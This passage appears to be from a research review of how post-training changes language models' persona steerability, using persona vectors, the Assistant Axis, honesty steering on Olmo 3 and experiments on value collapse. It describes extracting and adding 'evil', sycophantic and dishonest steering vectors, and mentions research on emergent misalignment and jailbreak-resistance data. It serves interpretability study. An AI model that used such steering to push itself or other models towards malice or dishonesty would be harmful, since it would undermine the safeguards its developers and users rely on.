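Most of the loss came from overconfidence. When Zhou and colleagues fitted one temperature per checkpoint, which divides all its log-odds by the same number, the loss fell to 0.005 nats or less. In the invented example, dividing the post-trained model's log-odds by five changes 90% and 20% to 61% and 43%, which is fairly close to the truth.

Changing the temperature can't correct a model that gets the direction of a difference between groups wrong. Of 141 group differences that were clear in one half of the survey respondents, 95% had the same direction in the other half. Olmo 3 got the direction right 60% of the time as a base model and 57% after post-training, and neither figure is distinguishable from guessing. So its persona prompts were already a poor guide to real people before post-training, which made its answers more emphatic but no more accurate about the direction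 of these differences.

### Reinforcement learning and stability across personas

Some developers would prefer a model to respond less to personas. If a mathematics assistant gets fewer answers right when the prompt calls it a carpenter, that is a nuisance. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, measure this with a persona stability score,

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{\min_p a_p}{\max_p a_p},$$

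where $a_p$ is the model's accuracy under persona $p$. They use 16 personas, including a physics professor, a lawyer and a kindergartener. A score of 0.5 means that the model gets half as many answers right under its worst persona as under its best.

A model can get a high stability score by playing a persona badly. One test question asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). Playing the kindergartener, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers from 1 to 10. After SFT on mathematics solutions, the model correctly derived $3\sqrt{13}$, writing as an adult would. The second answer gets the better stability score even though it is out of character.

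Oh and colleagues first compared released models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Stability ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 for Qwen3, 0.50 to 0.93 for Llama and 0.50 to 0.92 for Gemma 3. They take this as evidence that RLVR makes models more robust to personas, since Qwen3's training relied most on RLVR.

I don't think comparing Qwen3 with Llama can show that RLVR causes the difference in stability. The families differ in their pretraining and in every part of their post-training. Stability also rises with size among the Llama models, from 0.50 at 1B to 0.71 at 8B and 0.93 at 70B. Oh and colleagues say that only the largest of the five Qwen3 models went through RLVR. The others learned from the outputs of larger models, yet the 4B version scored as high as the 32B one. Qwen3 is still well ahead of Llama at 8B (0.96 against 0.71), but RLVR is only one possible explanation.

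Their first test of role-play has the same weakness. A judge model compared answers written as the kindergartener and rated Llama 3.1 8B's better in 50% of cases and Qwen3 32B's better in 33%, with the rest tied. The test used one persona and two models from different companies, and the Qwen model is four times the size of the Llama model.

### The style filter

Oh and colleagues also offer a theory of why RLVR might weaken characters. Suppose the model first picks a style $s$, then reasons in that style. If training rewards correct answers and penalises drift from a reference model with strength $\beta$, the best possible model picks styles with probability

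$$\pi^*(s \mid c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid c)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s, x)\right],$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\mu(s, x)$ is the chance that the reference model solves problem $x$ in style $s$. Styles that lead to more correct answers therefore gain probability.

For example, suppose a model speaks as an adviser 50% of the time, as a pirate 30% and as a small child 20%, with success rates in mathematics of 90%, 60% and 10%. If $e^{1/\beta} = 10$, the bracket is 9.1 for the adviser, 6.4 for the pirate and 1.9 for the child. The new shares are about 66%, 28% and 6%. The pirate's share falls only slightly because its success rate is fairly high.

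The filter is fairly weak. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the bracket becomes proportional to $\mu$, so the child's share levels off at about 3%. Only a style that never produces a correct answer disappears. By this argument, RLVR on mathematics should make incompetent characters rarer and mostly preserve the rest.

The theory has two limits that matter for Olmo 3. First, Ai2 left out the drift penalty, so $\beta$ is zero and any model that always answers correctly is optimal, however many voices it uses. Which of these models training produces then depends on the details of training, not on the formula. Second, the derivation assumes that a persona affects only style and that style then determines how well the model reasons. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning are entangled in practice. For example, one of their personas tells the model to be "dumb and lazy", which is an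 instruction about effort as much as tone.

### A controlled comparison from one starting model

Oh and colleagues got their better evidence by training several copies of the same model on the same grade-school mathematics problems, then testing the copies' role-play with PersonaGym. In this benchmark, judge models score answers to questions about an assigned persona. The table gives the scores for persona consistency, which reflect how well a model keeps to its assigned identity.

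| Training | Stability on MATH500 | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT on standard solutions | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| SFT with persona prompts, standard solutions | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| SFT with persona prompts, solutions rewritten in character | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| RLVR | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RLVR with persona prompts (PerMix-RLVR) | 0.818 | 3.41 |

SFT on standard solutions damaged role-play the most. When GPT-5-mini rewrote the solutions to suit the persona in each prompt, consistency ended slightly above where it started. Both cases used SFT, so SFT alone can't explain the damage. The results fit the idea that SFT narrows a model towards the voices in its examples.

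The evidence that ordinary RLVR lowers persona scores is much weaker than the evidence for SFT. PersonaGym's published averages are all multiples of 1/32, as they would be if two judges each scored 16 personas. On that assumption, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a drop in total score from 102 to 98, which one judge could cause by scoring four personas one point lower. The total drops by 21 points after SFT. It rose by seven with PerMix-RLVR, which puts a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt but still rewards only correct answers. I would treat the SFT result as real and the two RLVR results as suggestive until someone repeats them with more personas.

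Oh and colleagues label the starting model "Base", but it is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The experiment therefore measures what further training does to an existing assistant. It provides little evidence about what happens when a true base model first becomes one.

### Recalling an answer and overriding a default

So far the prompt has named the persona. A prompt can also give examples of how someone answers and leave the model to work out what they are like. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can use such examples. In the first, called capability elicitation, the examples help the model recall something it already knows, such as how to label a film review as positive or negative. In the second, called in-context steerability, the examples have to override what the model would otherwise expect, as when it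 reads twenty of a stranger's survey answers and predicts the next one.

Sorensen and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks that required overriding a default, the instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary capability tasks, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 and less accurate in 2. Prompt format probably doesn't explain the lower accuracy on the override tasks, because the researchers tried three formats on each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result.

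Accuracy understates the effect of post-training. When Gemma predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4% after post-training, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10 nats because it became far more confident in its wrong answers. Llama's loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76 nats, so the size of the problem depends on the training recipe.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, or that it may train models too heavily on tasks with one right answer. They test neither idea, and they compare only the first and last models in each lineage. Running the same tests on Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 checkpoints would show whether the damage happens during SFT, when most of the loss of variety occurs.

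### Why answers become less varied while persona effects grow

In the Olmo 3 Instruct lineage, the variety of default answers fell by about two thirds while persona effects more than doubled. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) measured the default character by giving the checkpoints 1,652 requests for advice and having a judge model sort the replies into five advisory personas. The most common was the "Healer", who comforts people while respecting their ability to decide for themselves.

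| Checkpoint | Variety of default answers (base = 100) | Size of persona effects (base = 1) | Healer's share of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Instruct SFT | 62 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Instruct DPO | 39 | 2.6 | 78% |
| Instruct, finished | 34 | about 2.6 | 74% |

A single change can make a model both more uniform and more responsive. Suppose a base model's log-odds are 1 for a risk-taker and −1 for a cautious person, and DPO multiplies all log-odds by 1.8. Two answers from the same persona now differ 24% of the time instead of 39%, so each character is more predictable. Two answers from opposite personas differ 76% of the time instead of 61%, so the characters are further apart. Multiplying all log-odds by 1.8 is the same as sampling the old model at a temperature of about 0.56, which doesn't remove a character from the weights.

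This probably explains part of what DPO does, given how well a single multiplier fits its effect on personas. It doesn't explain SFT, which changed persona effects unevenly and, judging by Kumar and colleagues' figures, moved the default towards one kind of adviser.

A persona effect can grow while the model becomes harder to steer, because the subtraction that defines the effect removes the model's default preference. Suppose a base model's log-odds of giving reassuring advice are 1, and an instruction to be blunt lowers them by 2. The chance of reassurance falls from 73% to 27%. If post-training raises the default log-odds to 6 and doubles the instruction's effect to 4, the chance falls only from 99.8% to 88%. The gain is 2, but the instruction no longer changes what the model usually does. Reports of gains should therefore also include the answer with no persona and how often the persona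 changes the preferred option.

Kumar and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern in free text. In situations where a constructive challenge was the best response, the finished Instruct model produced one within six attempts only 8% of the time. When the prompt included guidance taken from a human reply, the figure rose to between 22% and 23%. The model can evidently challenge people, which counts against the idea that post-training removed the character. But it still failed more than three-quarters of the time, even when given the answer's general approach. Kumar and colleagues didn't give the base model the same guidance, so their results don't show whether post-training made these challenges harder to elicit.

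The type of persona also matters. Zhou and colleagues' attributes describe ordinary people, such as a freelancer or someone who uses a wheelchair, and developers have no reason to train an assistant to resist playing them. Their results fit the view that post-training selects a default and leaves other characters available, but they don't test cruel or dishonest characters, which training seems most likely to have removed. Responding to a one-line label is also different from inferring a trait from evidence about a person. Because an assistant is trained to follow instructions, it may well respond more strongly to "you are cautious" and still be worse at recognizing caution in twenty examples of someone's choices.

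### What one forced choice misses

A one-token choice between A and B may not predict how a model plays a character, which can take hours. For the Olmo models, it's uncertain whether the choice predicts even a one-sentence answer. Zhou and colleagues tried to confirm their survey results with sampled answers, but they couldn't reliably sort the replies from Olmo's post-trained checkpoints into the two options, so they could confirm the results this way only for other model families.

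In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations of more than 100 rounds. They had seven finished models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

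The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted help with tasks. Answers to a personality test moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. The models also refused harmful requests more often, moving back towards their usual rate. None of the conversations came close to filling a model's context window, so the persona instruction was still in context.

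*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews similar findings, including one of significant drift within eight rounds. It also describes a common explanation, that the model pays less attention to the opening instruction as the conversation grows. If that fully explains the drift, a base model should lose its character about as quickly as a finished one. If post-training creates a default character that the model tends to return to, the drift should speed up after SFT or DPO. Luz de Araujo and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they tested only finished models, but we can do so by comparing checkpoints from each stage of training.

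The persona effect can also be measured during a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) describes a method in which a separate copy of the model answers a fixed set of questions before each turn, and its answers never enter the conversation. A researcher could use the forced choices as those questions and report $d_t / d_0$, the share of the original effect that remains after $t$ rounds. With invented numbers, a DPO checkpoint might start at 2.7 and fall to 0.6 after 30 rounds, while the base model goes from 1.0 to 0.8. The DPO checkpoint would look far more steerable on the usual one-question test, but the base model would show the larger effect by round 30.

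In the first run, all checkpoints should read the same conversation, written by a different model. If each checkpoint instead continued from its own replies, one that slipped out of character early would fill its context with evidence that it is an ordinary assistant, and the test could not separate the first slip from its effects. A second run that does use each checkpoint's own replies would then measure how much early slips cause later ones. The topics also need to match, because Lu and colleagues found that even the default Assistant drifts from its usual character in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all when the user wants help with code.

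## Measuring character traits in a model's internal activations

The tests described so far judge a character by what the model writes. Anyone with the weights can also look for the character in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. If a villain no longer appears in a model's answers but the villain's pattern of activations remains, post-training may have hidden the character without removing it.

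### How to extract and use a persona vector

After each layer of a language model, every token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers that later layers use and modify. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these activations. Shifting the activations along it strengthens a trait in the model's output, and shifting them the opposite way weakens the trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for finished assistants. To adapt it to base models, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the system prompts with their third-person descriptions of Alex. They extract the vector for the trait "evil" in four steps.

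1. Write five pairs of contrasting descriptions. In one of each pair, Alex enjoys causing harm, and in the other he works for people's wellbeing. Combine each description with 20 everyday situations.
2. Have the checkpoint continue each text. A judge model scores the continuations for the trait and for coherence, and only those that pass on both counts remain.
3. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote, separately for the evil and the kind continuations.
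4. Subtract the second average from the first:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

Subtracting the averages largely cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as their topics. For example, if activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 7) for the evil texts and (1, 3) for the kind texts, the persona vector would be (3, 4), which has length 5.

To steer a model, the researchers add the vector to the activations $h$ at the same layer while the model writes:

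$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert v \rVert$ is the vector's length, $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation vector in the model being steered, and $c$ sets the strength. With $\mu = 20$ and $c = 0.1$, steering adds (1.2, 1.6), a vector of length 2. At a checkpoint with $\mu = 60$, it adds a vector of length 6. Both are 10% of the typical activation length. Without this scaling, the second checkpoint would also get a vector of length 2, only about 3% of its typical activation length, and the trait would seem to have weakened. Activation sizes vary a lot over pretraining, so comparing checkpoints requires this correction.

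The steering effect is the average trait score with the push minus the average score without it, measured on 20 new situations. A vector can have a positive steering effect without producing much of a character. On the final Olmo 3 7B base, the standard evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100, with large differences between answers. A bigger push would raise the score further but make the text less coherent.

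### Four traits from pretraining to the finished model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining (roughly 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens). The evil vector was close to full strength at about that point, but the humorous one still barely worked at the end of pretraining. The traits may have formed earlier without being detected, because the method only works on checkpoints that can already write coherent text.

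They then used the pretraining vectors to steer the SFT, DPO and finished versions of Olmo 3 Instruct. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, so post-training can't have created these traits from nothing. Studying the finished model alone could not have shown this. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds a small set of persona directions in one instruction-tuned model but does not establish whether pretraining or post-training produced them.

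The vectors keep "the same direction" only loosely. The earliest ones have a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees, though that is still far closer than two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be. Evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories each steer the model, but they also have cosines below 0.5 with one another and bring out different kinds of evil. For example, steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. A test with one vector could therefore miss the loss of a particular kind of villain.

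The vectors' effects weakened at different stages of post-training. At SFT, only the impolite vector weakened, as one would expect after training on millions of polite answers. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened at DPO, and RLVR reduced the effects only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that most of the suppression happens at DPO.

The other three traits seemed to get stronger at SFT. The paper attributes this to traits being easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. But that doesn't explain cases where a vector already extracted from the base model has more effect on the SFT checkpoint than on the base model. The switch from continuing text to answering chat prompts is a likelier cause.

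The drop at DPO doesn't have this problem, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints both answered in the chat format. It is the study's most useful result about a training stage, though it comes from one training run and one judge model. It doesn't mean that DPO made the model safer in every respect. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO in the same lineage. The two findings are compatible if DPO made the model harder to push towards malice but also made it put less weight on safety in ordinary answers.

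Steering may have a weaker effect after DPO because the model's default has moved further from evil, so the same steering strength no longer reaches it, or because later layers have stopped responding to the direction. Varying $c$ would help separate these explanations. If the SFT checkpoint reaches an evil score of 50 at $c = 0.2$ and the DPO checkpoint reaches it at $c = 0.35$, the trait is intact but further from the default. If the DPO checkpoint becomes incoherent before it reaches 50, it may have lost the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept $c$ fixed for each trait, which was the right choice for comparing checkpoints but doesn't show which explanation is correct.

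The main results held for Apertus 8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its finished model. That model was otherwise generally easier to steer than Olmo's.

### The Assistant Axis

Four traits are a small sample of the characters a model can play, and Lu and colleagues mapped a much larger space using 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge labelled each answer as fully, somewhat or not in character. If at least ten answers were fully in character, they averaged those answers' activations to get a role vector. Answers that were somewhat in character could produce a second vector.

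The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differed most. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the evaluator and consultant end of this direction but somewhere in the middle of the others.

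Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for roles played fully. Steering a model along this axis changes how fully it adopts a role. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The model could still play the role more fully, but its default identity had prevented it from doing so.

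The researchers tested what the axis meant before post-training by extracting it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the corresponding base models. They gave each base model openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions per opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about therapists and consultants, more friendly and helpful self-descriptions, and fewer completions about people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The base models already had a direction associated with helpful human professionals, and post-training seems to have built the Assistant at that end.

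A further check on Gemma found nearly the same main directions in the base model, and Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the axes of base and finished models looked very similar. But in the Gemma check, the base model only processed answers that the finished model had written. The match shows that the base model's activations distinguish a bard from a consultant in text it is given, but it doesn't show that the model can play them equally well.

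### Repeating the map at every stage

Lu and colleagues compared only the first and last models in each lineage, and nobody appears to have mapped the full set of roles at checkpoints from each training stage. Doing this for Olmo 3 would show when the default character moves to the edge of the space and whether the other roles stay where they were. If the default moves at SFT while the pirate, the ghost and the consultant remain far apart, that would suggest training selects a default without removing the other characters. Removal would be more likely if the role vectors bunch together, so that a pirate's activations become hard to tell from a consultant's.

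One way to measure bunching comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which studies what happens to a Qwen3 model's personas after fine-tuning. It records one activation vector for each prompted persona and computes the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions. If personas vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 10. If one direction has three quarters of the variance and another has the remaining quarter, it is 1.6. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure computer code than before. Only about seven percentage points of that drop were specific to the insecure code, because training on secure code also lowered the ratio. There was one training run of each kind, so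 the size of the drop is uncertain.

Researchers comparing checkpoints from different training stages have to decide which model generates the answers. The full procedure requires 330,000 role answers per checkpoint and drops any role for which too few answers pass the judge. The number of remaining roles would be informative, but the participation ratios at different stages would cover different sets of roles. Running every checkpoint on the same answers, as with the Gemma base, and then having each generate a smaller set of its own takes less compute and makes the stages easier to compare. The shared answers test whether a checkpoint distinguishes the roles, and its own answers test whether it can play them.

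### Steering honesty in Olmo 3

Clark steered Olmo 3 stage by stage with AntiPaSTO, his add-on for pushing a model towards honesty or dishonesty. It changes the model's weights instead of adding a fixed vector to its activations. Clark argues that the direction that best separates honest from dishonest text may not be the one that controls the model's behaviour. In his tests on Gemma 3 1B, adding a fixed vector changed none of the answers about honesty.

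The next table gives the scores on moral dilemmas and the share of answers that flipped. The unrelated questions, such as those about a favourite colour or simple arithmetic, are controls that honesty steering shouldn't affect.

| Lineage | Measure | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Steering score | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| | Honesty answers flipped | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| | Unrelated answers flipped | 24.1% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
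| Think | Steering score | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| | Honesty answers flipped | 9.6% | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| | Unrelated answers flipped | 12.3% | 9.2% | 22.5% |

Clark suggests that Instruct became harder to steer because of its safety data. Its training includes datasets such as WildJailbreak, which are used to train models to resist manipulation, and Clark thinks they may create filters that detect and block attempts to override the model's persona. Clark also suggests that Think's training on reasoning leaves its internal structure more flexible. Nobody has tested this explanation. The score also fell sharply at DPO in Think, so the difference between the lineages comes mostly from changes before and after that stage.

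The numbers are too small to support much of an explanation. Clark's best small models score above 30, and runs with different random seeds typically vary by 5 to 7 points. The largest gap in the table, between 0.3 and 6.4, is about the size of that variation, and Clark gives no spread for the Olmo scores. The steering also flipped unrelated answers more often than honesty answers at every stage. The drops at DPO are in the same direction as the result for evil and sycophantic traits, but they add very little evidence for it.

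Clark describes the effect of plain prompting on Olmo 3 as about zero, but in the full results prompting scored 10.8 at Instruct SFT, higher than AntiPaSTO at any stage, and fell to 0.0 after DPO. This drop deserves a follow-up. If it replicates, it would mean that Olmo largely stopped responding to instructions to be honest or dishonest at DPO, the same stage at which its responses to ordinary attributes such as age and risk tolerance grew stronger.

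### The dimension of representations in Tülu 3.1

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how many directions a model uses overall, without choosing any trait. Li, Agrawal and colleagues fed each checkpoint thousands of web texts, recorded the last layer's activation at the end of each text, and computed the effective rank. Effective rank applies the Vendi score's formula to the shares of variance along the principal directions, so it gives an effective number of directions instead of an effective number of answers.

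In Tülu 3.1 8B, the effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. To see whether the fall affected behaviour, Li and colleagues gave the model problems from a US mathematics competition and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than the DPO checkpoint it had started from when both had 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had 256.

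The order can reverse. For example, suppose the starting model solves an easy problem in 5% of attempts and a hard one in 0.5%, and RLVR raises the rate on the easy problem to 30% but lowers the rate on the hard one to 0.05%.

| Chance of at least one correct answer | Easy, 16 attempts | Hard, 16 attempts | Easy, 256 attempts | Hard, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56% | 8% | nearly 100% | 72% |
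| After RLVR | nearly 100% | 1% | nearly 100% | 12% |

The trained model scores higher with few attempts because it solves the easy problem more often. With many attempts, both models solve the easy problem, and the starting model scores higher because it occasionally solves the hard one. A rare character could become even rarer in the same way, without a tester noticing the change in 16 answers.

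The effective rank measures how differently a model represents thousands of different texts, not how many characters it can play. It rose during SFT, the stage that removed most of the variety from answers in the other Ai2 models. These results are compatible because the variety studies compare a model's answers to a single prompt. Li and colleagues also describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the findings don't establish that the lower rank caused the loss at 256 attempts.

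An overall measure such as effective rank can also miss directions that have little variance but matter to the model's behavior. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on science questions barely changed (97.0% to 96.6%). When they kept only those ten, it fell to 15.5%. Most of what the model needed for the task lay in the other directions, and the same could be true of what it needs to play a particular character. Tracking characters would require computing the effective rank from persona prompts instead of web texts.

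### Why a surviving direction does not make a character reachable

Steering pushes the activations directly, whereas a prompt has to get the model to move them itself. Let $a$ be how far the activations lie along a character's direction, and suppose the character appears when $a$ is above 3. Then, in a simplified form,

$$a = a_0 + g\,p + s,$$

where $a_0$ is the default position, $p$ is the strength of the prompt, $g$ is how strongly the model responds to it, and $s$ is the push from steering.

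A base model with $a_0 = 0$ and $g = 4$ plays the character after a one-line instruction ($p = 1$), which gives $a = 4$. Post-training might change these values to $a_0 = -2$ and $g = 0.5$. The same instruction then gives $a = -1.5$, and a prompt four times as strong gives $a = 0$. A steering push of 6 with no prompt gives $a = 4$, so the character appears. A researcher who tested only steering would report that the character had survived, even though a user who could only write prompts would never see it.

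There is good evidence that post-training can change how a model's answers relate to what it represents internally. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations. When asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the models often got the order backwards, although the probes separated the two kinds of text well. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers about whether statements containing "not" were true. The probes could already identify true statements almost perfectly in the base models, and post-training led several of those models to use that information in their answers.

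In the two models that Laubrock could follow stage by stage, authorship judgments changed during SFT. Swapping activations between checkpoints showed that, from the middle layers onward, the change was in the tokens after the text, such as those of the question, rather than in the tokens of the text itself. By analogy, a model might encode "you are a ruthless landlord" well and still fail to use it when it starts to answer.

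Reinforcement learning may also separate what a model's activations encode from what the model outputs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows an Olmo 3 RL-Zero model through 2,400 steps of training on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe for the same information showed no trend. As the paper notes, not detecting a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

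Authorship and recall are quite different from character, but Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap for their five advisory personas. Probes on the model's activations at the prompt identified the approach that suited a request more accurately than the replies expressed it. Training the model to imitate human advice could widen the gap, making the right approach easier to read from the activations while the advice got worse. Steering changed how often each persona appeared but didn't reliably produce good advice, so it can evoke a character's manner without the judgment needed to play that character well.

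Measurements of a character may also depend on how the prompt introduces it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of the finished Gemma 3 4B into separate features and compared three settings: the default Assistant, assigned roles such as an English teacher, and characters in stories. At the middle layer they studied, the Assistant shared 44 features with the assigned roles but only 7 with the stories. So when a persona vector comes from text about Alex, as in the Olmo study, its survival may be better evidence that the model can write about a villain than that it can speak as one.

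A staged study should therefore measure both the prompt's effect on the activations and the effect of steering. The prompt's effect is the difference between the activations with and without the persona prompt, projected onto the persona vector. When a checkpoint no longer plays a character it is told to play, the two measurements suggest different explanations.

| Does the prompt move the activations towards the character? | Does steering bring the character out? | Likely explanation |
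|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The default is too strong for this prompt, and a stronger one may work |
| No | Yes | The prompt no longer reaches the direction |
| Yes | No | Later layers ignore the direction or block its effect |
| No | No | The character may be gone, or the vector may be out of date |

The last case needs a second test with a new vector, because old vectors can work poorly on later checkpoints. Evil vectors extracted early in Apertus's training hardly affected the finished model, while later ones generally worked better. If the checkpoint can't write enough text in character to supply a new vector, the researcher can extract one from the checkpoint's activations as it reads text the base model wrote in character.

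## Finding out whether data, training method or chance caused a change

If a persona weakens between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the cause could be DPO itself, the change in data or learning rate, or the random order of the training examples. Comparing the two checkpoints can't separate these influences. Comparing Olmo 3's Think and Instruct lineages can't either, because they differ in both data and starting point.

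Public lineages also usually come from a single training run. Suppose a persona score drops by 20 points during DPO. If Ai2 had shuffled the same preference pairs differently, the score might have dropped by 12, and we can't tell from one run how likely that is.

With public data and code, a researcher can rerun a training stage and change only one thing. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen of Goodfire, whose team changed single components of the Olmo pipeline and compared the results with the official checkpoints. Other groups have trained models on deliberately one-sided data or repeated the same recipe with different random seeds.

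### Training models towards one side of a disagreement

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports the most controlled of these experiments. It uses CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The two answers express opposite ends of one of six value dimensions, which include individualism versus collectivism and indulgence versus restraint.

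In each run, Dierking and colleagues trained a model to prefer one pole of one dimension. Six dimensions with two poles each make 12 runs per model and setting. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the rewards come from a second model that has learned to predict which answer people prefer. They kept two of the seven topics, work and family, out of training.

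They tested each checkpoint in three ways.

| Measure | What the prompt asks | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Choose an answer, with no view named | Questions on which the model prefers the trained pole |
| Steerability | Answer according to a stated pole | Questions on which the model follows the instruction for both poles |
| Recognition | Say which answer expresses a stated pole | Questions on which the model is right for both poles |

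Under SFT, the models came to choose the trained pole by default on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Their steerability started high and fell later. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and steerability fell further when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker. Both effects also appeared on questions about work and family, so the models had learned something broader than the training topics.

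The training used only multiple-choice questions, but its effects also appeared in free text. Steerability lasted longer there than in multiple-choice answers. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still write arguments for it, though they became worse at this with more training.

Steerability in the final Llama checkpoints was near zero. A model scores on a question only if it follows the instruction in both directions, so one that always gives the trained answer scores 0%, while one that answers at random scores about 25%. A score of zero therefore means that the model ignores the instruction, though it may still be able to express the other view.

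### How a small preference takes over

RLHF and DPO aim at the same ideal model. If $r$ is the reward for an answer and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, the ideal model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Training "tilts" the original probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. If answers on one side earn $\Delta$ more reward than answers on the other, their odds grow by a factor of $e^{\beta\Delta}$. A larger $\beta$ here means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, so this $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one in the DPO loss.

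Even a narrow majority can dominate under this rule. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer individualist answers and 45% prefer collectivist ones. A standard reward model that reproduces this split scores individualist answers higher by $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. The next table shows what happens to a model that initially gives individualist answers 40% of the time by default and 1% of the time when told to answer as a collectivist.

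| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Individualist by default | Individualist when told to be collectivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 64% | 3% |
| 20 | 55 | 97% | 36% |
| 50 | 22,000 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The last column assumes that the tilt is equally strong when the prompt asks for the other view, although no training prompt did so. On that assumption, the default collapses first because its original odds were close to even. The instruction had set the odds at 99:1 against individualism, so overcoming it takes a much stronger tilt. The two losses appeared in the same order in the experiment.

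Real training usually stops before reaching the ideal end point that the formula describes. SFT has no reward or drift penalty of this form, but more steps still push the model towards the target answer. Dierking and colleagues also flipped 25% or 45% of the preference labels in some RLHF runs to weaken the majority, and they report default collapse across the setups they tested.

### Inability or refusal

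Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to tell whether a model was unable to follow an instruction or was refusing to. On most questions where steering failed, the model had also failed the recognition test. On a smaller group of questions, it recognised the right answer but didn't choose it, which is consistent with refusal.

They then took the final Llama checkpoints, which scored near zero on both steerability and recognition, and trained them only on recognition questions. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on held-out questions. The models mostly kept their trained default.

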